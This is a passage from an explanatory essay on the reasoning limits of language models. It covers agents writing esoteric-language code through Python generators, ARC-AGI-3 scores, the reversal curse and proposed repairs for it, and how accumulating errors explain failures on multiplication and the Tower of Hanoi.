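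The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a technique called *metaprogramming*. Nothing in the prompt suggested it. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. An author writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what every memory cell contains and which one the program is pointing to, but in Python the author can name the cells and reuse the same code for each comparison of two numbers.

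When Sharma and colleagues banned the technique, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Allowing the agents to use JavaScript or Rust instead of Python preserved most of the benefit, so the gain came from having a familiar language to work from.

Even under the ban, the two agents did far better than any model in the first study, which solved at most five Brainfuck problems. Only 20 of the problems are in the easiest group, so Opus 4.6 must have solved at least seven harder ones by writing Brainfuck directly, and GPT-5.4 at least nine. Being able to run and fix code explains part of the improvement, and metaprogramming explains much of the rest.

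They also tried to teach the technique to three weaker agents. Some received written advice to build a generator, test it and reuse its parts. Others also received a small, working Python library for generating programs, which contained no solutions to the test problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
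|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice alone made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, so they needed more than a suggestion of the idea. They could not build the basic parts themselves, but when given the parts, they could combine them to solve dozens of problems. Haiku 4.5 could neither build the parts nor combine them. More chances to run its code didn't help it either, while Opus 4.6 improved steadily with more runs.

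### Abstraction or a way round the test

A skeptic could say that an agent that solves Brainfuck problems in Python has turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and hasn't learned to program in Brainfuck. GPT-4 did something similar when it used code to number the letters of a shuffled alphabet. The agent's large drop under the ban seems to confirm that its skill is tied to languages it knows well.

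But the agent can't translate into Brainfuck without knowing how Brainfuck works. A model can turn a strange premise about headphones back into the usual one about dogs, ignore the change, and still get the right answer, whereas an agent that ignores Brainfuck's rules will write programs that don't run. It has to apply those rules correctly when it writes each helper function, and then it can stop thinking about them. Programmers call this abstraction too, and people have written compilers for the same reason since the 1950s. Banning metaprogramming is like banning scratch paper in a multiplication test, which would lower people's scores without showing that they don't understand multiplication.

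If abstraction means the ability to apply a rule when its symbols or setting change, the strongest agents have shown a good deal of it. They learned what the new commands do and used them to carry out an algorithm they already knew. They would be more flexible if they could write the new language as easily as the old one, but few people could do that.

A harder objection is that GPT-5.4 may have been recalling how to write a program that generates Brainfuck, since this is a well-known exercise and some such programs are public. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the strongest models' training data, so they claim only that the languages are much rarer in public code than ordinary ones, not that they were new to the models. Repeating the experiment with a language invented after a model's release would rule out recall of the language itself, though not of the general technique.

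### Games built to be unfamiliar

The ARC puzzles come closest to meeting that objection, because their designers invent a new rule for every puzzle and keep some secret. ARC-AGI-2 kept the original's colored grids but made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. EsoLang-Bench, by contrast, changes the language but states the task.

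People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the time of release. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference between Astra's scores comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls, among other things, how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the input. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

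That is clearly right for comparing models, but it is less clear which figure better reflects Astra's ability to work out new rules. A player who keeps forgetting what she has tried will do badly even if she reasons well, so the standard harness may understate this ability. But if OpenAI's features help select what is worth remembering, part of the credit for the 99.9% figure belongs to the people who designed them.

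With either harness, the rise since March is too large to be due to chance or a change in the test's rules. A model can now succeed at games that every frontier model failed six months earlier. The score does not measure how much practice on similar games this took, which Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on.

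## The reversal curse: what fails and what repairs it

Altered tasks test a skill, whereas the reversal curse concerns a single fact, and researchers can study it with facts they have invented.

### The experiments with invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always gave the name first and 30 that always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, because paraphrases had helped models to generalize in earlier work. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The test questions used new wordings.

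| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because answers had to match exactly, and a long description is harder to match than a name.

A model that never gives the right name might still have learned to assign it a higher probability. Berglund and colleagues tested this with facts that the training data stated name first. They gave the model the description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. As far as this test can detect, training on "Hawthorne composed it"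 did not make the model more likely to answer "Hawthorne" when asked "Who composed it?"

They then tried to remove the effect by varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama-1, using a dataset about 11 times as large and changing the fine-tuning method, but the models still failed on the reverse questions.

The reversal curse also affects instructions, not just names and descriptions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one group of Llama-1 models on instructions such as "Answer 'What was your favorite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'", and another group on the same instructions in reverse order, along the lines of "Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see 'What was your favorite book as a child?'" Both groups were given instructions for 1,100 questions, and for 1,000 of these the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. On the other 100, the first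 group answered more than 80% correctly. The second group answered less than 7% correctly, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to chance.

### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known example of the curse, Tom Cruise and his mother, comes from a test of real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as success.

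This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. They suspect that text about celebrities usually mentions the celebrity first and the parent second, but they could not check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, so they tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

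The selection of pairs also exaggerates the gap somewhat. The second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, while pairs on which it would fail in the other direction were not filtered out. But this could hardly explain a gap this large.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the American national anthem, whose lines nearly always appear in the same order. In March 2024, GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But it gave a wrong line when asked which one comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", although both questions are about the same pair of lines.

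### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts is very different from how a model learns most of what it knows. At about the same time, two other groups found the same asymmetry in other settings.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then details such as the date of birth. For half of the people, the training data also included questions that gave the details and asked for the name. Golovneva and colleagues, who include Allen-Zhu, repeated the experiment. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy at naming people in the other half was 0.0%, even when the question supplied all six details.

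Roger Grosse and others used *influence functions*, which estimate how much a given training example affects a given output. Berglund and colleagues report that this work covered models of up to 52 billion parameters after their normal training. When the prompt contains A and the answer is B, training examples in which A comes before B have far more influence than those in which B comes first. Examples with B first seem to help only by making the words of B more likely in general. Similarly, when the models translated English into Mandarin, examples with the Mandarin first had much less influence. The method relies on a series of approximations, and other researchers can't inspect the models because they are private. Still, the results support the view that the curse affects ordinary training and not only fine-tuning.

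### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with each invented fact in the prompt instead of the training data. They showed it three examples of the task and asked for the reverse of the fact. The three larger sizes of the model answered every question correctly. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, answered all of them correctly for one order and 96.67% for the other.

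The model only has to copy the answer from the prompt, so passing this test shows little logical skill. But passing does rule out the simplest explanation of the curse, that the models don't understand the reversed question.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented people. For facts that gave the name first, the models almost never produced the name when given the description, but they picked it from four options 65% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

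When a question lists names as options, a model can recall what it learned about each and see which fits. Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the models usually began with a name. This habit doesn't help with facts that gave the description first, because the models can't recall the description from the name. They scored between 22% and 31% on multiple-choice questions about these facts, about the same as guessing, although they could usually answer when given no options. In one case, the training text named Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names, the model wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, and chose him.

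These results suggest that the curse is a failure of retrieval. The models can use a name-first fact to answer a question about the description if something in the prompt lets them retrieve the fact in the direction they learned it. They do not seem to be simply picking the name that appeared most often with the description, because the names and descriptions appeared together just as often when the description came first, and the models failed in that case.

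### Why a stored fact runs in one direction

A small example shows how a network can learn a fact in only one direction. Suppose it has to learn that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. We represent each person as a list of four numbers. Alice is (1, 0, 0, 0), Carol is (0, 1, 0, 0), Bob is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Dan is (0, 0, 0, 1). The network stores what it learns in a matrix *W*, with a column for each possible input and a row for each possible output.

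| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Carol | Input: Bob | Input: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying *W* by the list for Alice picks out the first column, (0, 0, 1, 0), which is Bob. Multiplying it by the list for Bob picks out the third column, which contains only zeros. In general, if *a* and *b* are the lists for two people, the matrix that stores "*a* gives *b*" is *W* = *ba*ᵀ, and

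*Wa* = *b*(*a* · *a*) = *b*, but *Wb* = *b*(*a* · *b*) = 0

because *a* and *b* have no place in common. A person looking at the table could start from Bob's row and find Alice. The network never does this, because it only ever reads down the columns.

A language model turns such scores into probabilities. If training raises the two 1s to 5 and leaves the zeros unchanged, the probability of "Bob" given "Alice" is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 3), or about 98%. Given "Bob", all four scores are zero, so "Alice" has a probability of 25%, the same as every other name. Berglund and colleagues found this pattern, with the correct name no more likely than a random one.

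More training doesn't help. When the model reads "Alice's husband is Bob" from left to right and predicts "Bob", the input contains Alice but not Bob, so Bob's column doesn't affect the error and training leaves that column unchanged. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove this for a two-word sequence in a model with one layer and weights that start at zero. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer stays at one divided by the vocabulary size. They build on a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and others.

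Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reach a similar result by a different method. They study a one-layer transformer that learns *N* facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Many matrices fit these facts, and under their assumptions, training converges to the one that is simplest in a particular mathematical sense. The entries in that matrix that would lead from husbands back to wives do not favor the right wife, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives every wife exactly the same score.

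These proofs concern very small models. In a large model, the representations of Alice and Bob overlap and a fact passes through many layers, so the proofs don't guarantee that the reversed fact will score exactly zero. The experiments, however, show that the extra layers don't help much.

### Repairs that train the missing direction

The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob". Golovneva and colleagues do this by training on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. If names stay intact, "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise", so the model has to predict the son after seeing the mother. Another version cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses their order. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, fine-tuned on statements about invented people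 like those of Berglund and colleagues and asked about them in the reverse order.

| Fine-tuning text | Given the description, asked for the name | Given the name, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Also reversed, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Also reversed in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The chunks matter because a model that has learned a description backwards, word by word, can't easily produce it forwards. In a test with made-up code words, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names and 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping each name whole gave 100% for both.

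The gains were much smaller for real people. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and asked them to name a celebrity when given a parent's name. With ten attempts per question, the model with ordinary training succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best model with reverse training 10.4%. Small models answer few such questions correctly in either direction, so this result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at a larger scale. On a set of standard benchmarks, the random-chunk model averaged 48.8%, slightly below the 49.4% of a model trained with the same computing power on twice as much text.

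After reverse training, the models in the biography experiment named the right person 98% to nearly 100% of the time when they had all six details, but almost never when they had only the date of birth. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all the other details, so the models apparently learned to predict it from those details together.

Another approach hides words and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides, which is how developers train BERT, an older kind of language model. A variant for chatbot-style models puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the full sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared the two methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using several sets of invented facts, most of which appeared in both directions in training. They tested the models on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one direction.

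| Invented facts | Ordinary training | BERT-style training | Copy with blanks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The two repairs used different models for the nonsense words and the celebrities, so we can't tell from the table which is better. The first column is relevant to the dispute about training data. The symbol set had 20,000 facts, and the model saw all but 200 of them in both directions. If varied practice were enough to teach a general rule, the model should have learned to reverse these relations and done so for the remaining 200. It did not, and neither did the models that had practiced on half of the 100,000 biographies. Adding more ordinary examples does not seem to fix the problem.

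Andrew Lampinen and others proposed another repair in 2025, in which a model reads a training document in its prompt, writes out what follows from it, including the reversed statements, and then trains on what it wrote as well as the document. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that adding data can work, but warn that it may distort the statistics of ordinary language or require people to write paraphrases.

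### Diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. A *diffusion language model* starts with a text of only blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In training, it learns to restore words removed at random from sentences, using the words on both sides, so many researchers expected it to avoid the reversal curse.

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and three ordinary ones on facts stated in one direction. The table shows the models' accuracy in the other direction. T-REx is a collection of facts on many subjects.

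| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Jeon and colleagues point out that training on sentences with blanks doesn't fully explain this advantage. A diffusion model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" with "Alice" blanked out learns to restore "Alice" when "Bob" comes later in the sentence, but in "Bob's wife is Alice", "Bob" comes first. They argue that the model can still use the same stored link, because the position of "Bob" affects how strongly the model attends to the word but not the information it takes from the word.

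They tested this by comparing three ways of representing position in one-layer models. On sequences of ten tokens, all three models did almost perfectly in the trained order. In the reverse order, accuracy was 99.8% with a method that keeps position almost entirely separate from content, 43.1% with the method most current models use, and 11.5% with one that mixes position into the content. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, whether a fact can be reversed depends on the design of the network as well as the choice of training text.

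He, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DiffER* that diffusion models suffer from the reversal curse too. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B" and then on questions in the same direction. It correctly answered 92.00% of the questions about A's parent but only 46.73% of the questions about B's child. Jeon and colleagues report a similar figure, 43.7%, for the same model and direction. The two groups disagree mainly about what to compare this result with. It is much better than the results for Llama and Qwen, but only about half of LLaDA's own score in the direction it was trained on.

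Not all of that loss is due to direction. When He and colleagues kept the direction and changed only the wording, from "Who is A's parent?" to "Whose child is A?", accuracy fell to 24.45%, lower than for the reversed question. The effect of direction is clearer for facts about companies and their chief executives, where rewording the question lowered accuracy by about six points, while accuracy on both reversed questions was below 1%.

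The training may have contributed to this, because in the second stage He and colleagues always showed the model the question and hid only the answer, so it trained in only one direction for 50 rounds. Their repair keeps names whole and adds a few hundred examples of reversed facts and inverse relations. It raised the score on B's child only from 46.73% to 49.83%, and the scores on the reversed company questions only to about 3%.

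### The identity bridge

All of these repairs show the model the missing direction in some form. Ma and colleagues instead add sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an *identity bridge*. They prove that a one-layer transformer trained with these sentences ranks the right wife above every other answer, even though its training data contains no fact that leads from a husband to a wife.

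A reduced version with one couple shows why this can work. As before, the columns are inputs and the rows are outputs:

| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | *x* |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The lower left entry is the fact that Alice's husband is Bob. The two 1s on the diagonal come from the identity sentences. No sentence says anything about *x*, the link from Bob back to Alice, so training is free to choose it. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that training of this kind prefers a matrix with a small *nuclear norm*, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble one another. For this matrix

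(nuclear norm)² = 3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|

which is 5 when *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum, 4, when *x* = 1. The simplest matrix therefore contains the reverse link. Without the identity sentences only the lower left entry has to be 1, and the simplest matrix has zeros everywhere else, including *x*. The full proof also has to deal with the words for the relation, so that the model can tell a question about Bob's wife from one about Bob's name.

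The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". A model might learn something like this from ordinary text, but the proof only shows how a model could reverse a particular fact once it knows which relations are inverses, not how it would learn that.

In practice the method is fragile. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples, and it answered about half of the reversed questions, compared with none after ordinary fine-tuning. The version that worked used the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six repetitions of each original fact. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, because the model learned to repeat the name in the question and answered about 60% of the time that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close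 to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and 10% for three-token names such as Catalina.

The wording that worked also contains more information about the relation than the plain one. A model that works out internally that "Alice's husband" is Bob gets some practice in going from Bob to Alice, even though the sentence doesn't mention him. It would still have to combine two facts without writing anything down.

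### Whether two entries make one fact

Someone who knows that Bob is Alice's husband seems to know a single fact that they can express in two ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the repaired models more likely store two separate facts.

Their simplest evidence comes from repeating the repairs without ever hiding the first item of a fact, so the model never had to predict "Alice" from "Bob". Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% in all three sets of facts. The repaired models had therefore learned the reverse separately rather than working it out from the original fact, because hiding words at random had trained both directions.

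The researchers also recorded the network's activity just before it answered a question about a fact and just before it answered the reverse. The two patterns were no more alike than those for randomly paired facts. A simple statistical classifier also could not reliably distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and another one. For the models trained on copies with blanks, this was true even when the other fact was unrelated.

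This second kind of evidence is less conclusive. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, so it would have missed a more complicated link between the two directions. They also took their measurements just as the model was about to answer "Bob" to one question and "Alice" to the other. Patterns that lead to different words may well differ even if they draw on the same stored fact.

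If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, a repaired model resembles a bilingual dictionary, with one half for each direction. Such a dictionary is useful, but correcting a mistake in the English–French half leaves it in the French–English half. Berglund and colleagues cite work in which Kevin Meng and others changed individual facts inside an ordinary model and found that the changes did not carry over to the other direction. Repeating this experiment with repaired models would test this idea more directly than comparing patterns of activity.

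However, a model that stores a fact twice may still have learned an abstraction. In the identity-bridge proof, the links from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Alice are also separate entries in the matrix, but training fills in the second because of the first. A model that has learned the general rule should be able to reverse a fact whose reverse it never had to predict. Reversed text and blanks can't show this, because they train the reverse of every fact. They are practical because nobody has to write out the reversed facts by hand, but they don't supply the missing generalization. The identity bridge comes closer, and its 50% on a small model is the best evidence here that left-to-right training can produce some of that generalization.

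Critics who say that language models lack systematicity can point out that models failed to learn a rule from thousands of examples, though their opponents can reply that the same models readily apply the rule in context.

### Newer models

Jeon and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5-4B, a recent model trained in reasoning, and it still scored between 0% and 3% on the reversed questions in the table. Its developers' improvements had evidently not changed how fine-tuning stores a fact. Size made no difference among the GPT-3 models of 2023, so this result suggests that the largest models of 2026 may fail in the same way, but a test of a model with only 4 billion parameters can't confirm it.

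Jeon and colleagues also limited every answer to 32 tokens, too few for a useful chain of thought. With more space, a reasoning model could list possible names and recall what it knows about each, giving itself the candidates that Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions supplied. This should work for the mother of a film star, where the likely candidates are famous, but much less well for an obscure composer. Jeon and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning helps a model use facts it has already retrieved but does not guarantee that it can retrieve them.

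Asking a new chatbot to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would prove very little. Articles about the curse have repeated his name after hers since 2023, so a model can now learn the answer in the direction that GPT-4 missed. A model that can search the web doesn't even need to have learned it, because the search puts the fact in its prompt. To test whether the curse persists in a frontier model, researchers would have to fine-tune it on newly invented facts stated in one direction, then ask for the reverse with and without a chain of thought.

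## Why accuracy falls as steps are added

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve one fact, but models also fail on long problems even when they can do each step on its own. In 2023, GPT-4 was almost perfect at the smallest multiplication problems, but Dziri and colleagues found that it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. ChatGPT was correct 55% of the time.

### Computation graphs

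Dziri and colleagues describe a calculation with a *computation graph*, which has a point for each number in the calculation and arrows to it from the numbers it depends on. To calculate 7 × 49, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then we multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The *depth* of the graph is the number of arrows in its longest chain. Here it is four, because the longest chain runs from the digits to 63, then to the carried 6, to 34 and to 343. The *width* roughly measures how many intermediate results the solver has to keep track of at once. Longer numbers make the graph both deeper and wider.

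They tested two other tasks. One was a logic-grid puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house, which pet they own and so on. The other used *dynamic programming*, a method that solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. The model is given a list of small whole numbers and has to choose those with the highest total, without choosing two numbers that are next to each other. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4, even though 5 is the largest number.

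Accuracy collapsed on all three tasks as the problems grew. Worked solutions in the prompt helped, but the benefit disappeared on the largest problems.

### Training on 1.8 million products

To test whether the models had simply had too little training on these tasks, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. They used every pair of numbers up to a size limit (three digits by three and four by two, but not four by three) and set aside a fifth of the pairs for validation and testing. GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems within the limit, so it had not just stored a table of answers, but its accuracy dropped sharply on longer numbers. The same happened after training on about 142,000 number lists and 41,000 logic puzzles.

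They then trained GPT-3 on *scratchpads*, which write out every step of the calculation. Again it was almost perfect on problems like those in its training and failed completely on deeper or wider ones. Some networks learn a general rule only long after they fit their training data, so the researchers also kept training for up to 60 passes through the multiplication problems, at a cost of $50,000. Accuracy on longer problems did not improve. Known limits on what a transformer can compute don't explain the failure, because all three tasks are within those limits.

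These results suggest that GPT-3 learned a narrow procedure for problems of the sizes it had practiced. Irie and Lake might blame the training, since nothing in it rewarded GPT-3 for handling longer numbers. But the scratchpads showed GPT-3 the full written method, and a pupil who has learned that method on three-digit numbers can usually extend it to four.

### Signs of pattern matching

Dziri and colleagues propose that models solve such problems by *subgraph matching*, which means recognizing pieces of a calculation from training and joining them. They found that the pieces of correct solutions occurred much more often in the training data than those of incorrect ones.

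This evidence is weaker than it seems because the measure, as defined, counts the steps the model wrote rather than the steps the problem required. Every calculation in the training data is correct, so a wrong step can hardly match anything there, and some of the difference probably comes from the measure itself. Common pieces may also be easier even for a solver with a general method.

Errors in multiplication are better evidence that models use shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 123 × 457 must end in 1 because 3 × 7 is 21. The first digit is also fairly easy to guess from the first digits of the numbers. The models picked up both patterns, so their wrong answers often began and ended with the correct digits.

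Models also reached correct answers through incorrect steps. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of its training for that test, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written steps. It can't have got those answers by following the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorized common products, though it may also have worked the answers out in a way the steps don't show.

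### Errors that add up

Their other explanation is that small errors accumulate. When they checked each written step, they usually found fewer new mistakes than steps that were done correctly but started from a wrong number. We would expect this of any solver that occasionally makes a mistake and doesn't notice.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p* and all *n* steps with probability

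P(success) = *p*ⁿ

To have an even chance of success, it needs *p*ⁿ = ½, so *p* must be ½ to the power 1/*n*.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how demanding this is. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

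| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move for an even chance | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.79% | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | almost 0% | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks and less than 1% of the time with 9. The model is no worse at any single move with 9 disks, but it has to make 16 times as many, so its success rate seems to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks.

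Scores that follow this curve don't show whether a model has learned the general rule, because a model using a narrow procedure can also go wrong once in a hundred steps. A drop in accuracy *per step* when problems become unfamiliar would be better evidence that the model lacks the rule. For example, its accuracy might fall abruptly just beyond the largest problem size in its training data. Or it might choose the wrong move in a large puzzle even when researchers give it the correct current position, and make the same mistake every time they ask.

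By this standard, the fine-tuned GPT-3 does seem to have lacked the rule. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one takes 12. If a model gets 99% of the shorter problems right, accumulating errors should lower its score only to about 98.7% on the longer ones. Such errors can't explain the sharp drop in accuracy on problems larger than those used in fine-tuning.

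GPT-4's scores are less clear. It solved 59% of the problems that required nine one-digit products. At the same error rate per product, it would solve about 23% of problems with two five-digit numbers, which require 25 products, but its accuracy on the largest problems was close to zero. Its error rate may have risen with the length of the problem, or the extra additions and carries may cause more errors than this rough estimate accounts for.

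Dziri and colleagues also prove a result about errors in a procedure that repeats the same step. Let *ε* be the chance of an error at each step, and *c* the highest chance of getting back to the correct value after an error. As the number of steps grows, the success rate falls exponentially toward a limit of at most

*c* / (*c* + *ε*)

The proof assumes that *c*, the chance of repairing an error at each step, is much smaller than *ε*, the chance of making one, because it considers only recovery by luck. With *ε* = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, the limit is 9%. But a model that checked its work might have a 10% chance of repairing an error at each step, which would raise the limit to 91%. The proof applies to any solver that makes mistakes, including a person. Accuracy on long problems therefore depends on both how often a model makes errors and whether it notices them.

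### The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning models might do better because they often check and correct their work. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested this with four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules: Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World, Checkers Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers by slides and jumps) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

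"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, both kinds of model scored zero. For Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

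The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how far such models can scale their reasoning. When they gave the models the algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

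Much of the Tower of Hanoi result in Shojaee and colleagues' paper is what we would expect from accumulating errors. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks and none with 9. The 8-disk result corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move, and at that rate R1 should solve about 3% of the 9-disk puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues made 25 attempts at each size, so R1 would fail all the 9-disk attempts about 43% of the time without any change in its ability.

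They point out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10 disks. This is also unsurprising, because a model with 99.3% accuracy per move has an even chance of making a mistake within about 100 moves. The mistakes Claude sometimes made before move 50 with 12 disks are harder to explain, because with a constant error rate the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks.

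### The objections

The best-known reply is by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It makes three main objections:

- Writing out every move for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle could exceed the model's output limit. Some models stopped deliberately, and one explained that it did so "to avoid making this too long".
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the test counted these cases as failures.
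- When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing in this reply, which some people cite as a refutation, and says the model would have been first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. An early version misstated how many tokens each move takes and overestimated how quickly the total grows. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before 9 disks, far below the 12 or 13 at which they would run out of tokens, and that the programming test was too small for firm conclusions. The objection about River Crossing, however, is mathematical and correct.

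In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles. A solution to the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000.

They also tested whether random word choice caused the collapse. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When they made R1 always choose the most likely word, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks instead of 9. This is good evidence that random choice did not cause the collapse. Errors could still have accumulated, because a model's most likely next move can also be wrong.

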